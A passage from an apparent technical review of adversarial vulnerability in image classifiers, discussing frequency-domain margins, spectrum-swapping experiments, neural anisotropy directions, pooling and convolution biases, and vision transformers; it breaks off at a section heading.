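Wani and colleagues conclude that the model's decisions depend on both coarse and fine detail. Their results rule out fine detail as the only way to fool such a model, but do not show that the model is equally vulnerable in both bands. Each restricted attack did about as well as the unrestricted one, so the size limit may have been loose enough to hide a difference between the bands.

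Random noise changed about half of the model's answers whether it was coarse, fine or spread over the whole spectrum, whereas rotating the image changed only 12%. Some of the answers that the attacks changed might therefore have changed with almost any added noise. Repeating the attacks with a much smaller limit on perturbation size, and comparing them with random noise of the same size in each band, would show whether the model is more vulnerable in one band than in others.

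## Exchanging the low and high frequencies of the training images

If the data determine where a network is weak, as the third prediction assumes, rearranging the data's spectrum should move the weakness. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by training networks on images with their low and high frequencies swapped. They first measured how far ordinary images lie from the decision boundary at each frequency.

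### Margins within a band of frequencies

The margin within a set of directions S is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer while staying inside S. For a linear classifier with weights w, it equals

|wᵀx| / ‖w_S‖,

where w_S is the part of w that lies in S. The numerator is the same for every S, so a band of frequencies with twice the weight has half the margin.

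Deep networks have no such formula, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary with a flat surface and steps towards that surface. They restricted its steps to one band at a time. DeepFool may miss the shortest perturbation, so the lengths it finds are upper limits on the true margins.

To define the bands, they applied the DCT to whole images, which gives a square grid of waves with horizontal frequency increasing along one side and vertical frequency along the other. They took square blocks along the diagonal, from the coarsest waves to the finest. For ImageNet they used 14 blocks of 16 by 16 waves, and for MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used overlapping blocks of 8 by 8. Every block within a dataset contains the same number of waves. Adding up whole rings of the spectrum would favor fine detail, because the rings contain more waves at higher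 frequencies.

Margins were small at low frequencies and large at high frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, but nearly even across frequencies on CIFAR-10. On each dataset, results were similar for several convolutional architectures and for off-diagonal blocks. With random perpendicular directions in place of the DCT waves, all blocks had about the same margin, because each random block contains a similar share of the directions that matter.

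In the linear model, these margins mean that the weights fall with frequency on MNIST and ImageNet. If the power spectrum is 1/f², this requires the difference between the class means to fall faster than 1/f² (b greater than 2). CIFAR-10 fits b = 2, which also matches the flat spectrum of the perturbations that Yin and colleagues measured. The simplest low-variance explanation, that networks are always most vulnerable to changes in the finest detail, therefore fails on two of the three datasets.

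The heat map by Yin and colleagues covers only the frequency range of the first four of the 14 blocks, and the large margins on ImageNet lie mostly beyond that range. The high error across most of the map therefore need not conflict with the ImageNet result.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already made heat maps that include the finest ImageNet frequencies. The four convolutional networks they tested were relatively robust to high-frequency noise but sensitive to low and middle frequencies, most of all to middle ones. When each pixel could change by at most 20/255, a single wave from the sensitive range, the same for every image and network, changed 62–76% of predictions, while random noise changed 15–20%.

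Both heat maps show some robustness to the coarsest waves, but the margins do not. The first ImageNet block extends to about 8 cycles in each direction, so a few waves inside it that the network is robust to would hardly affect its margin.

### Reversing the spectrum

Large margins at high frequencies might come from the network rather than the images, since a convolutional network could be insensitive to fine detail whatever its training data. To rule this out, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues applied the DCT to each image, flipped the grid of coefficients horizontally and vertically, and converted the result back into pixels. The flip swapped the coefficients of the coarsest and finest waves. A smooth patch of sky, for example, becomes a fine checkerboard.

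The exchange loses no information and leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. Networks trained and tested on exchanged images were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, except on ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy with ordinary images | Accuracy with exchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

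Some of the ImageNet loss may have occurred because the researchers stopped training after 68 of the 90 planned passes and did not tune the settings for the new images.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins also reversed, becoming small at high frequencies and large at low ones, although the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were already too even across frequencies for a reversal to show, but one did appear in adversarially trained networks.

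The prediction therefore holds, at least on the two datasets where the test could detect a change. The same architectures had opposite weak points when trained on opposite spectra, so the weak points cannot come from architecture alone. The weak points did not mirror each other exactly, however, so architecture may still have some influence. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) examined this influence by ranking the directions along which each architecture most readily separates data, and reversing CIFAR-10 along those directions instead of frequencies.

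The result is informative because convolutional networks, with their small shared filters, do not treat all directions in pixel space alike. In a fully connected network, the exchange would almost certainly reverse the margins, whatever had made them uneven. Such a network's random starting weights usually favour no direction, and the exchange is only a change of axes, so gradient descent would take equivalent steps on the original and the altered images.

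The exchange cannot show which property of the data matters, because it gives each fine wave both the variance and the class difference that a coarse wave used to have. Inverse-variance weighting predicts that the margins will be exchanged too, but so does the simpler idea that networks are sensitive wherever they find useful information.

### Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues next removed information instead of moving it. They made a low-pass version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the lowest 16 by 16 DCT waves in each colour channel, a quarter of the total. They trained three networks on each version and tested them on both:

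| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, low-pass test | Low-pass training, ordinary test | Low-pass training, low-pass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |

The DenseNet-121 trained on low-pass images had large margins at high frequencies. In the finest block, 95% of test images had a margin above 5. The network had learned to ignore fine detail, yet its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

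The ordinarily trained DenseNet-121 scored only 27.45% on low-pass images, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute to decision boundaries in the high frequencies. Removing fine detail also changes an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does.

But the size of the change alone cannot explain the failure. Going from low-pass to ordinary test images adds back exactly the detail that filtering removed, and this slightly improved the performance of networks trained on low-pass images. Whether a change of this size severely harms a network's performance therefore depends on the images it was trained on.

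The three ordinary networks lost between 28 percentage points of accuracy (VGG-19) and 66 (DenseNet-121) on the low-pass test. All three were trained on the same images, so the training data do not fully determine how much a network depends on fine detail.

Further training could also remove existing sensitivity. After a few extra passes through the low-pass images at a small learning rate, an ordinary DenseNet-121 became insensitive to high frequencies and scored 90.79% on ordinary test images. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained a network on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together, one with the coarsest quarter of the waves and one with the finest:

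| Stage of training | Accuracy on coarse copies | Accuracy on fine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| 30 more passes, coarse copies only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| 30 more passes, both copies | 86.1% | 59.11% |

The first row is further evidence for the second prediction, that low-variance directions predict the class. The finest quarter of the waves is enough to classify more than half of the test images correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. In the second stage the network completely lost the ability to classify images from these waves, and its high-frequency margins grew. Both changes largely reversed in the third stage.

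Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it. A plain linear classifier would keep its old sensitivity to the fine waves unless a penalty on large weights shrank it, because the coarse copies do not vary along those waves. The deep networks had such a penalty. They also apply the same filters to coarse and fine patterns, so learning about one can overwrite what they learned about the other.

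The corresponding experiment on MNIST is harder to reconcile with inverse-variance weighting. The researchers removed the lowest 14 by 14 waves from the digits, and a ResNet-18 trained on what was left scored 98.71% on test digits filtered the same way. Its margins grew at low frequencies, and it relied on the fine detail. So the fine detail of MNIST digits has low variance and is almost enough to identify them, yet networks trained on ordinary digits have large margins at high frequencies and seem to make little use of this detail.

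This is consistent with the Gaussian model if the fine detail only repeats information in the coarse detail, because the optimal weight on redundant information is small. Alternatively, the network may stop improving during training once it can solve the task using the coarse detail. Experiments on photographs and digits can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows exactly which features the images contain.

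### One useful direction among a hundred

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated 10,000 points in 100 dimensions to have a case with a known answer. Along one direction, u₁, every point of one class lay at +5 and every point of the other at −5. The other 99 directions contained only Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They rotated the data randomly so that u₁ did not line up with any single input coordinate.

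They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 500 units, which classified all test points correctly, and compared it with logistic regression. The median margins for 1,000 points were:

| Directions available to the perturbation | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The other 99 directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of those 99 | 102 | 193 |
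| A random 3-dimensional subspace of all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The network was about five times as easy to fool along u₁ as through all 99 noise directions together, so it had mostly learned to ignore the noise. Logistic regression ignored the noise better, with a ratio of about 15. Even a linear classifier gives the noise some weight, because a finite sample always contains chance correlations between the noise and the label.

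These figures contain an unexplained factor of two. If the classes lie at +5 and −5, a boundary midway between them is 5 units from each, but the reported margin is 2.5. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) gives the same description and numbers. Logistic regression shows the discrepancy too, so the classes were probably 5 units apart in the actual data instead of 10. This would not affect the comparison between directions.

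The experiment confirms that the network is most sensitive along the direction that carries the class signal, but it provides little evidence about the role of low variance. Within each class, u₁ has no variance, so inverse-variance weighting would rely on it. Over the whole dataset, however, u₁ has the highest variance of any direction, because the gap between the classes is larger than the noise. A network that relied on large, useful signals would therefore also be most sensitive along u₁.

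### A small clean feature beside a large tangled one

The second synthetic dataset has both a small signal and a large one. As before, the two classes lie at +ε and −ε along u₁, with no noise, but now ε is small. Along a second direction, u₂, the classes alternate, with the positive class at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 and the negative class at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. The other 98 directions contain noise with a standard deviation of 1.

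Either feature alone is enough to classify every point, using one threshold at zero along u₁ or eleven thresholds along u₂. A linear classifier that uses only u₂ has a single threshold, so it gets at most 58% of the points right. Inverse-variance weighting would put essentially all the weight on u₁, where the classes differ and the variance within each class is zero.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same kind of deep network for many values of ε, and every network reached 100% test accuracy. When ε was below 0.2, the networks were almost insensitive to u₁ and had learned the alternating pattern along u₂. Their behavior switched abruptly above 0.5, where they separated the classes with u₁ alone. Changing the random seed did not change these results.

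The low-variance explanation is wrong about the first case and right about the second. When ε is 0.2, a boundary across u₁ would lie only 0.2 from each point, while the boundaries across u₂ can lie 5 away. Because the network doesn't use the small feature, it is much more robust than the linear rule would have made it. When ε is just above 0.5, the network uses a boundary only about half a unit away, although it could have kept one ten times as far. Neither case involves overfitting, because the network made no errors on new points.

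Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to connect points of the same class by straight paths through a single region, and finds such a solution only once ε is large enough. Two ordinary difficulties may also contribute. Gradient descent learns slowly along directions with little variance, as Haldar and colleagues found, and the small feature is hard to isolate from the noise. If u₂ is ignored, a linear classifier with 99.9% accuracy must have a weight vector within about 4° of u₁ when ε is 0.2, but only within about 9° when ε is 0.5.

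Increasing the amount of training data can cause similar switches, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). The paper finds that networks tend to choose the feature that gives the shortest combined description of the rule and the labels. The dataset size at which the preferred feature changes depends on how predictive and how complex the competing features are. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used 10,000 points throughout, so the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 may not hold for larger datasets.

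### Separating variance from usefulness

In the second synthetic dataset, either feature solves the task alone, so the network loses no accuracy by ignoring the other. A better test uses overlapping classes, for which the best classifier needs both features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) constructed such data, with two Gaussian features hidden in a 100-dimensional input. Enlarging either feature increased the difference between classes and the spread within each class by the same factor, so it did not make the feature more predictive.

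Such a change should not affect the optimal classifier's decisions. If one feature is 64 times larger than an equally predictive one, inverse-variance weighting gives it a weight 64 times smaller, so the two count equally. Linear models came close to this. Deep nonlinear networks relied too much on the larger feature, and they preferred it even when it was less predictive if the difference in size was great enough. The preference grew with depth. A ResNet-18 showed a similar bias on images of coloured shapes, where it favoured the shape that covered more pixels.

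Deep networks therefore consistently favour high-variance features, relative to inverse-variance weighting. This makes them less vulnerable than the optimal linear rule, but not necessarily robust. If a network gave the smaller feature only a tenth of its optimal weight, that weight would still be 6.4 times the weight on the larger one. Hermann and colleagues measured which feature decided the network's answers, but not its margins, so their results do not show how much vulnerability remains.

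Using both features would also have improved accuracy only slightly. When each feature is 90% accurate and they are as correlated as in the paper's data, the best combination reaches only about 92%. A network might use a small feature more if it added more to accuracy.

An experiment on photographs could combine their method with margins by frequency. Take a block of fine waves in CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks do use the fine detail, and make three altered versions of the training and test images:

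1. Shrink the block's coefficients to a tenth of their size in every image. The variance falls by a factor of 100 and the class difference by a factor of 10, so the block is exactly as useful as before.
2. Swap the block's coefficients between randomly chosen images. The variance across the dataset stays the same, but the block no longer predicts the class.
3. Swap the coefficients only between images of the same class. This keeps the block's own information about the class but breaks its links with other frequencies, such as the alignment of waves at an edge. It serves as a control for the second version.

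The images would have to remain unrounded, because rounding adds noise that could swamp the shrunken waves. After training the same network design on each version, one would measure the margin within the block. The possible explanations make different predictions for the first two versions, though not for the frequency exchange:

| Change to the images | If only low variance matters | If only usefulness matters | Inverse-variance weighting |
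|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange low and high frequencies | Margins reverse | Margins reverse | Margins reverse |
| Shrink one block to a tenth | Margin falls | No change | Margin falls to a tenth |
| Swap one block between random images | No change | Margin rises | Margin rises |

The large high-frequency margins on MNIST and ImageNet count against the idea that only low variance matters. Shrinking the block would decide between the other two ideas. If the margin fell, but by less than a factor of ten, the shortfall would measure the bias towards large features that Hermann and colleagues found. If the margin rose, the network would have stopped using the block, as the synthetic network did with its small feature when ε was below 0.2.

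## How architecture decides which directions a network uses

In the Gaussian model, the optimal weights depend only on the data, so the fourth prediction is that networks of different designs rely on the same directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* with artificial images that contain exactly one useful direction, which they could place anywhere in the spectrum.

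### One useful wave in a noisy image

Every image has the form

x = εyv + w,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a direction of length 1, and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction except v. The classes lie at +ε and −ε along v with no spread around those points, so inverse-variance weighting would use v alone. In the main experiment, ε was 1 and σ was 3. Over the whole dataset, the variance was therefore 1 along v and 9 in every other direction, which makes v a low-variance direction whether or not one separates the classes first.

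The images had 32 by 32 grey pixels, and v was a single Fourier wave. For each wave, the researchers trained new classifiers on 10,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. Logistic regression generalised perfectly for every wave. DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and a VGG network also fitted nearly all the training images, but they classified new images well only for some waves, and DenseNet-121 only for a few. For the other waves, they had used the noise to memorise the training images.

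Logistic regression probably succeeded because it cannot memorise this many images. Using only the 1,023 noise directions, a linear classifier can fit random labels on only about 2,000 images, so it has to use v to fit 10,000. A deep network has no such limit, and its solution depends on what gradient descent finds first.

Without noise, the three deep networks generalised at every frequency, but they did worse as the noise grew. Even with little noise (σ = 0.5), they took much longer to learn some waves than others. The researchers used one untuned training recipe, so a better one might reduce the number of failures. But the recipe was the same for every wave, so it cannot by itself explain why a network learned one wave and missed another. The fourth prediction therefore fails in its strict form.

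### What pooling does to fine waves

Pooling layers shrink an image inside the network by combining neighbouring values, for example by averaging them. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all the pooling layers, accuracy became nearly equal across frequencies. Test accuracy improved even though removing pooling gives a network more capacity to memorise, so the failures were not simply due to the networks' size.

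Average pooling weakens fine waves, and because it reduces the number of pixels, it also causes aliasing, in which different waves become indistinguishable. In a row of 32 pixels, for example, keeping every second pixel makes a wave of frequency 15 look like one of frequency 1. Noise at frequency 1 then mixes with a signal at frequency 15.

The researchers derived the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after pooling. If pooling reduces a row of D pixels to M = D/S and the signal is in wave ℓ, this accuracy is

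1 − Q( (√2ε/2σ) · γ(ℓ) ), with γ²(ℓ) = S·|m(ℓ)|² / Σₖ |m(ℓ + kM)|².

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, m(ℓ) is the factor by which averaging scales wave ℓ, and k runs from 1 to S − 1. The numerator measures how much of the signal survives, and the denominator how much noise aliases onto it. The factor S seems to be a mistake, because subsampling scales signal and noise equally, but it does not affect the ranking of the waves.

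A direct calculation for a 32-pixel row averaged in pairs, with ε = 1 and σ = 3, gives these values:

| Frequency of the signal | Signal remaining | Share of the aliased noise remaining | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.098 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 79% |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 55% |
| 15 | 0.098 | 0.995 | 51% |

This loss is unavoidable only if pooling acts directly on the image. In a real network, convolutional layers come first and could remove the noise before it aliases. The analysis therefore also covers a linear model that multiplies each wave by a trainable gain, pools the result and applies a final layer of weights. The best possible accuracy in this model is the same for every wave, but some waves are harder to learn.

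The reason is the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step gradient descent can take. The signal contributes curvature in proportion to ε²m(ℓ)², while the noise contributes up to σ² times the largest value of m². The ratio between them,

ζ(ℓ) = ε²m(ℓ)² / (σ² max m²),

controls the speed of learning. If ζ is much greater than 1, training finds the wave quickly. If it is close to 1 or lower, the noise makes the weights oscillate and progress is slow. In the 32-pixel example, ζ is about a hundred times smaller at frequency 15 than at frequency 1. A deep network could therefore memorise the training images long before it finds a fine wave, even if the wave's information passes through the network intact.

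### Finding the preferred directions without training

Fourier waves were a convenient choice for these tests, but an architecture's preferred directions need not be waves. Testing random directions instead would reveal little, because the networks did about equally well on most of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore found a way to compute the preferred directions, or neural anisotropy directions (NADs), without any training data:

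1. Give the network random starting weights.
2. Compute the gradient of its output with respect to the input pixels, ∇f.
3. Repeat this for many sets of random weights and average the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ.
4. Take the eigenvectors of the average and rank them by eigenvalue, from largest to smallest.

Whereas principal components rank directions by the variance of the data, NADs rank them by how strongly an untrained network responds to them.

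The argument for this method starts from the simplest task, separating an input x from x + v. A network can do this only if its output changes along v, and for small v the change is about vᵀ∇f. If G is the averaged matrix, at most a fraction vᵀGv/η of random networks have a squared change of η or more. Few random networks can therefore separate inputs along a direction with a small eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue does not guarantee that many networks can, and the bound does not cover trained networks, which are not random.

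The better support comes from experiments in which the researchers placed v along each NAD in turn. Test accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last, whereas it had not fallen steadily with frequency. Accuracy fell earliest and most sharply for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although they perform best on ImageNet among the tested designs.

In the simple pooling model, the NADs are Fourier waves in order of m, so they run from coarse to fine, but this order doesn't hold in real networks. The NADs of DenseNet-121 jump between frequencies, and each NAD of ResNet-18 combines many waves, with a comb-like spectrum of spikes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not identify the cause, but aliasing is a likely one. ResNet-18 shrinks images mainly by applying its filters at every second position. Waves that alias onto each other reach the later layers as a single pattern, so the network responds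 to all of them together.

### NADs and photographs

The researchers next tested whether NADs affect what a ResNet-18 learns from CIFAR-10. They added an artificial clue, called a carrier, to the training images. In each colour channel, they replaced the image's content along two neighbouring NADs with +0.05 or −0.05, and the pattern of signs identified the class. A network could fit the training set using the carrier alone, but the test images did not contain it.

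Test accuracy was very low when the carrier was on the first NADs, so the network had learned little from the natural features. The network generalised almost perfectly when the carrier was on the last NADs. Because the carrier has no variance within a class, inverse-variance weighting would rely on it whichever NADs it was on. The network seems to have relied on it only where the architecture made it easy to learn.

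The test images may account for part of this difference, because they still had their natural content along the carrier's directions. Content much larger than 0.05 acts as a strong false carrier and can override everything else the network has learned, but when the content is smaller, a network that had learned both the carrier and the natural features could still classify the image correctly. If photographs vary more along the first NADs than along the last, the test would therefore exaggerate the effect of position.

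In another experiment, the researchers reversed the order of CIFAR-10's components in the NAD basis, so that each image's content along the first NAD moved to the last, and so on. The reversal loses no information, and networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower than on the original images. Swapping low and high frequencies on the same dataset had lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

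The contrast suggests that convolutional networks adapt well to a reversed spectrum but not to data that conflict with their directional biases. However, the two reversals also affect the layout of an image differently. The frequency exchange keeps neighbouring frequencies together, so a detail in one corner stays roughly where it was. Because NADs are not in frequency order, reversing them probably scatters that detail across the image, where small filters cannot easily detect it. This may explain some of the lost accuracy.

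### Why convolution favours particular frequencies

Other parts of an architecture besides pooling affect which waves a network uses. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with several layers but no nonlinear steps. Such a network computes a single weighted sum βᵀx, so fully connected and convolutional versions can represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent selects different ones.

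If some linear classifier can separate the training data, there are usually many that can. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that training a fully connected linear network leads to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, whatever the depth. A convolutional network of L layers, with filters as wide as the image, instead tends towards a classifier that minimises

‖β̂‖ with exponent 2/L,

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β and every training input must reach a score of at least 1 in favour of its class. With two layers, this is the sum of the absolute Fourier weights. Minimising that sum favours classifiers that use few waves, and the preference gets stronger with depth. The proofs assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction.

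The preference arises because each convolutional layer multiplies each wave by its own gain, and the network's weight on a wave is the product of these gains across layers. Training raises each gain in proportion to the product of the others, so the weight on a wave grows faster as it gets larger. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a similar bias in diagonal networks, whose layers scale each input coordinate separately, just as a full-width convolution scales each wave separately.

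This preference can reduce robustness. Suppose the classes differ by ±0.11 along one wave and by ±0.1 along 99 others, with no other variation. The fully connected network uses all the waves, and its boundary lies about 1 unit from each class. The two-layer convolutional network uses only the strongest wave, so its boundary lies 0.11 away. Both classify every input correctly, but the architecture creates a ninefold difference in margin on the same data.

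The theorem does not establish whether the chosen waves are coarse or fine. Gunasekar and colleagues noted that filters narrower than the input, which practical networks use, could change the result.

### Small filters and fine detail

*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) argues that small filters push a network towards high frequencies. The argument rests on the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. A filter three pixels wide therefore always responds to a wide range of frequencies, whereas a filter as wide as the image can respond to low frequencies alone.

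Caro and colleagues state a theorem that, in linear networks, smaller filters concentrate more of β̂ in high frequencies. This cannot hold for every choice of weights, because a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels blurs the image, and stacking several such filters removes more fine detail. The uncertainty principle implies that a small filter responds to a broad range of frequencies, not that it favours high ones. The evidence for a high-frequency bias therefore comes mainly from the behaviour of trained networks.

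Caro and colleagues measured a perturbation's frequency as the frequency below which half of its energy lies. On five datasets, they compared convolutional networks with small filters, convolutional networks with full-width filters, and locally connected networks, which also have small filters but learn separate weights at each position. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perturbations against the small-filter convolutional networks had the highest frequencies. The locally connected networks did not show the same bias toward high frequencies, so the bias required both small filters and sharing those filters across positions.

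On greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of the network's weights at high frequencies fell as the filters widened from 3 pixels to the full image width of 32 pixels. The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

MNIST was an exception. An earlier version of the study, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), found no difference between the designs on MNIST and explained that its digits contain no useful high-frequency information. But the earlier filtering experiment on MNIST showed that the digits do contain such information. More likely, the coarse strokes make it redundant.

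### Planted signals at different frequencies

The most direct test in this work used a planted signal. Caro and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern in one band of the spectrum and added it to both the training and test images. Photographs vary less at high frequencies, so they made the signal weaker there to keep its signal-to-noise ratio similar: its strength was 0.5 in the low band, 0.05 in the middle band and 0.0005 in the high band. These are the test accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers, with the fully connected results taken from the 2020 version:

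| Design | No signal | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected, small filters | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Under inverse-variance weighting, a signal with the same signal-to-noise ratio is equally useful in every band. Only the convolutional network with small filters came close to using it equally in every band. The fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for any direction, missed the faint signal almost completely. This fits Haldar and colleagues' finding that learning is slow along low-variance directions. Small shared filters seem to speed up this learning, possibly because a shared filter learns from every position in the image at once, while a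 locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately at each position.

Depth also mattered, as the small-filter network reached only 53.6% accuracy in the high band with one hidden layer. Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks with a signal scattered over a random fifth of all frequencies. The signal raised accuracy from 56.7% to 98.8% for small-filter convolutional networks, but only from 48.5% to 59.6% for fully connected ones.

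Most practical networks combine pooling, which makes fine waves harder to learn, with small filters, which make them easier to learn, so their overall preference depends on which effect is stronger. Pooling makes a network less responsive to fine waves even before training. But a random filter of any width has the same average gain at every frequency, so a linear convolutional network without pooling starts with no preference. Its high-frequency bias must develop during training and therefore cannot appear in NADs computed beforehand.

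### Vision transformers

Researchers can use transformers to test the role of convolution in networks accurate enough for practical use. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. Perturbations against the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet. Smaller patches shifted the energy toward higher frequencies, as smaller filters do in convolutional networks.

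A standard vision transformer still contains one layer that works like a convolution, because it uses the same weights to convert every patch into features. When each patch had its own weights instead, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. This is good evidence that weight sharing matters, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

The 2024 version of the study extended the comparison to pretrained ImageNet models. Perturbations against purely convolutional models had the highest frequencies, those against vision transformers had the lowest, and those against models that combine convolution with attention were in between. The pretrained models may also have differed in their training data and methods, so the ImageNet comparison is less conclusive than the one on CIFAR-10. Its results agree with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that low and middle frequencies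 matter most in attacks on transformers.

The transformers were still vulnerable, even though the perturbations that fooled them were lower in frequency. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a multi-step attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every design, including fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and all the transformers. These success rates are too close to 100% to show which design is easiest to fool, but they do show that networks without convolution are still vulnerable, though in different directions.

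### Whether the preferences last through training

NADs describe untrained networks, so their relevance to adversarial vulnerability depends on how much training changes them. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) analysed the matrix G, whose eigenvectors are the NADs. They proved that at the start of training, G changes in proportion to the data's covariance S in a wide fully connected network with one hidden layer, and in proportion to GSG in a linear convolutional network with pooling. In the convolutional case, G therefore changes quickly along a direction only if the data vary along it and the architecture already responds to it.

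In the simplest case, a linear model with random starting weights, training first shrinks the weights along the directions of highest variance. The random weights along low-variance directions last longer.

Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that this pattern continues throughout training. Their Geometric Invariance Hypothesis holds that a network's sensitivity hardly changes along directions to which the untrained network barely responds. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) summarises this as NADs persisting through training. The hypothesis allows more change than that summary suggests, since the data can still reorder the directions to which the network responds strongly.

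Movahedi and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with two classes that form concentric circles in a plane and contain only noise in all other directions. A fully connected network learned to separate the circles in any plane, but a ResNet-18 seldom did so in a randomly chosen one. The ResNet-18 succeeded when it responded strongly to both axes of the plane and failed when it responded strongly to only one.

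They also trained networks on two Gaussian datasets with random labels. One varied most along the first NADs, and the other along the last. The networks' sensitivities changed far less on the second dataset, as the hypothesis predicts. Both datasets had the same variances, assigned to different directions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the match between data and architecture.

A third test, on CIFAR-10 images, is harder to interpret. The researchers labelled the images by their position along a single direction and found that networks generalised worse when the corresponding eigenvalue of GSG was smaller. But the eigenvalue may be small because the data vary little along that direction, not because of the architecture. The researchers also added noise with a fifth of the average pixel variance before computing the labels. If the images' variance along a direction were a hundredth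 of the average pixel variance, the noisy labels would match a simple threshold rule only about 57% of the time, so any classifier would perform poorly.

The experiments on photographs used ResNet-18 without batch normalisation and the transformer without its corresponding layers, because these layers make G difficult to compute. Normalisation might help a network learn directions that it initially neglects, so it remains uncertain how far the hypothesis applies to standard networks.

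Floros and colleagues extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A widely used convolutional design did worst on data that varied along a single low-frequency wave. They studied generation rather than classification, but their result is another case where an architecture does not consistently do better on coarser patterns.

### A filter on low-variance signals

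A small extension of the Gaussian model shows how data and architecture could work together. It is an original, unpublished derivation. Suppose the architecture multiplies direction i by a fixed gain gᵢ before a linear classifier acts on the result, and a penalty on large weights adds a constant τ to every variance. In terms of the original input, the weights are then

wᵢ = μᵢ / (σᵢ² + τ/gᵢ²).

Where the variance is much larger than τ/gᵢ², the gain hardly matters and the weight is the usual μᵢ/σᵢ². Where the variance is much smaller, the weight is about gᵢ²μᵢ/τ, so it depends on the architecture and the class difference but not the variance. Stopping training early would have a similar effect to the penalty.

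For example, suppose the variance falls as f⁻² and the class difference as f⁻¹·⁵, with τ equal to the variance at frequency 4. Raising the gain from 1 to 4 increases the weight at frequency 1 by only 6%, but multiplies the weight at frequency 16 by more than eight. Architecture therefore has the most influence in the low-variance directions, where inverse-variance weighting predicts adversarial vulnerability.

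This model accounts for the main results. A carrier on the last NADs has a low gain, so a ResNet-18 does not use it, even though the carrier predicts the class perfectly. Small shared filters act like a higher gain at high frequencies, though this gain develops during training, and they let a network learn a faint signal that other networks miss. Different architectures should agree most closely along high-variance directions, which may partly explain why perturbations often transfer between them.

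In this account, architecture alone cannot make a network use a direction, because a direction along which the classes do not differ gets no weight at any gain. The frequency exchange supports this, since it moved the weak points without changing the architecture. But the data alone do not determine which low-variance signals a network learns, so predicting its weak directions in advance would require measuring the class differences, the variances within each class and the architecture's gains on the same photographs.

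## Image datasets on which the optimal classifier is known

The fifth prediction is that the optimal classifier, meaning the most accurate one possible, is itself vulnerable to small perturbations. Experiments on photographs cannot settle this, because computing the optimal classifier requires knowing the distribution the images come from, which nobody knows for photographs. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) avoided the problem by generating images from distributions they chose. They found that the optimal classifier is vulnerable for some distributions and robust for others, and that convolutional networks were vulnerable even where the optimal classifier was robust.

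### Building images from a known distribution

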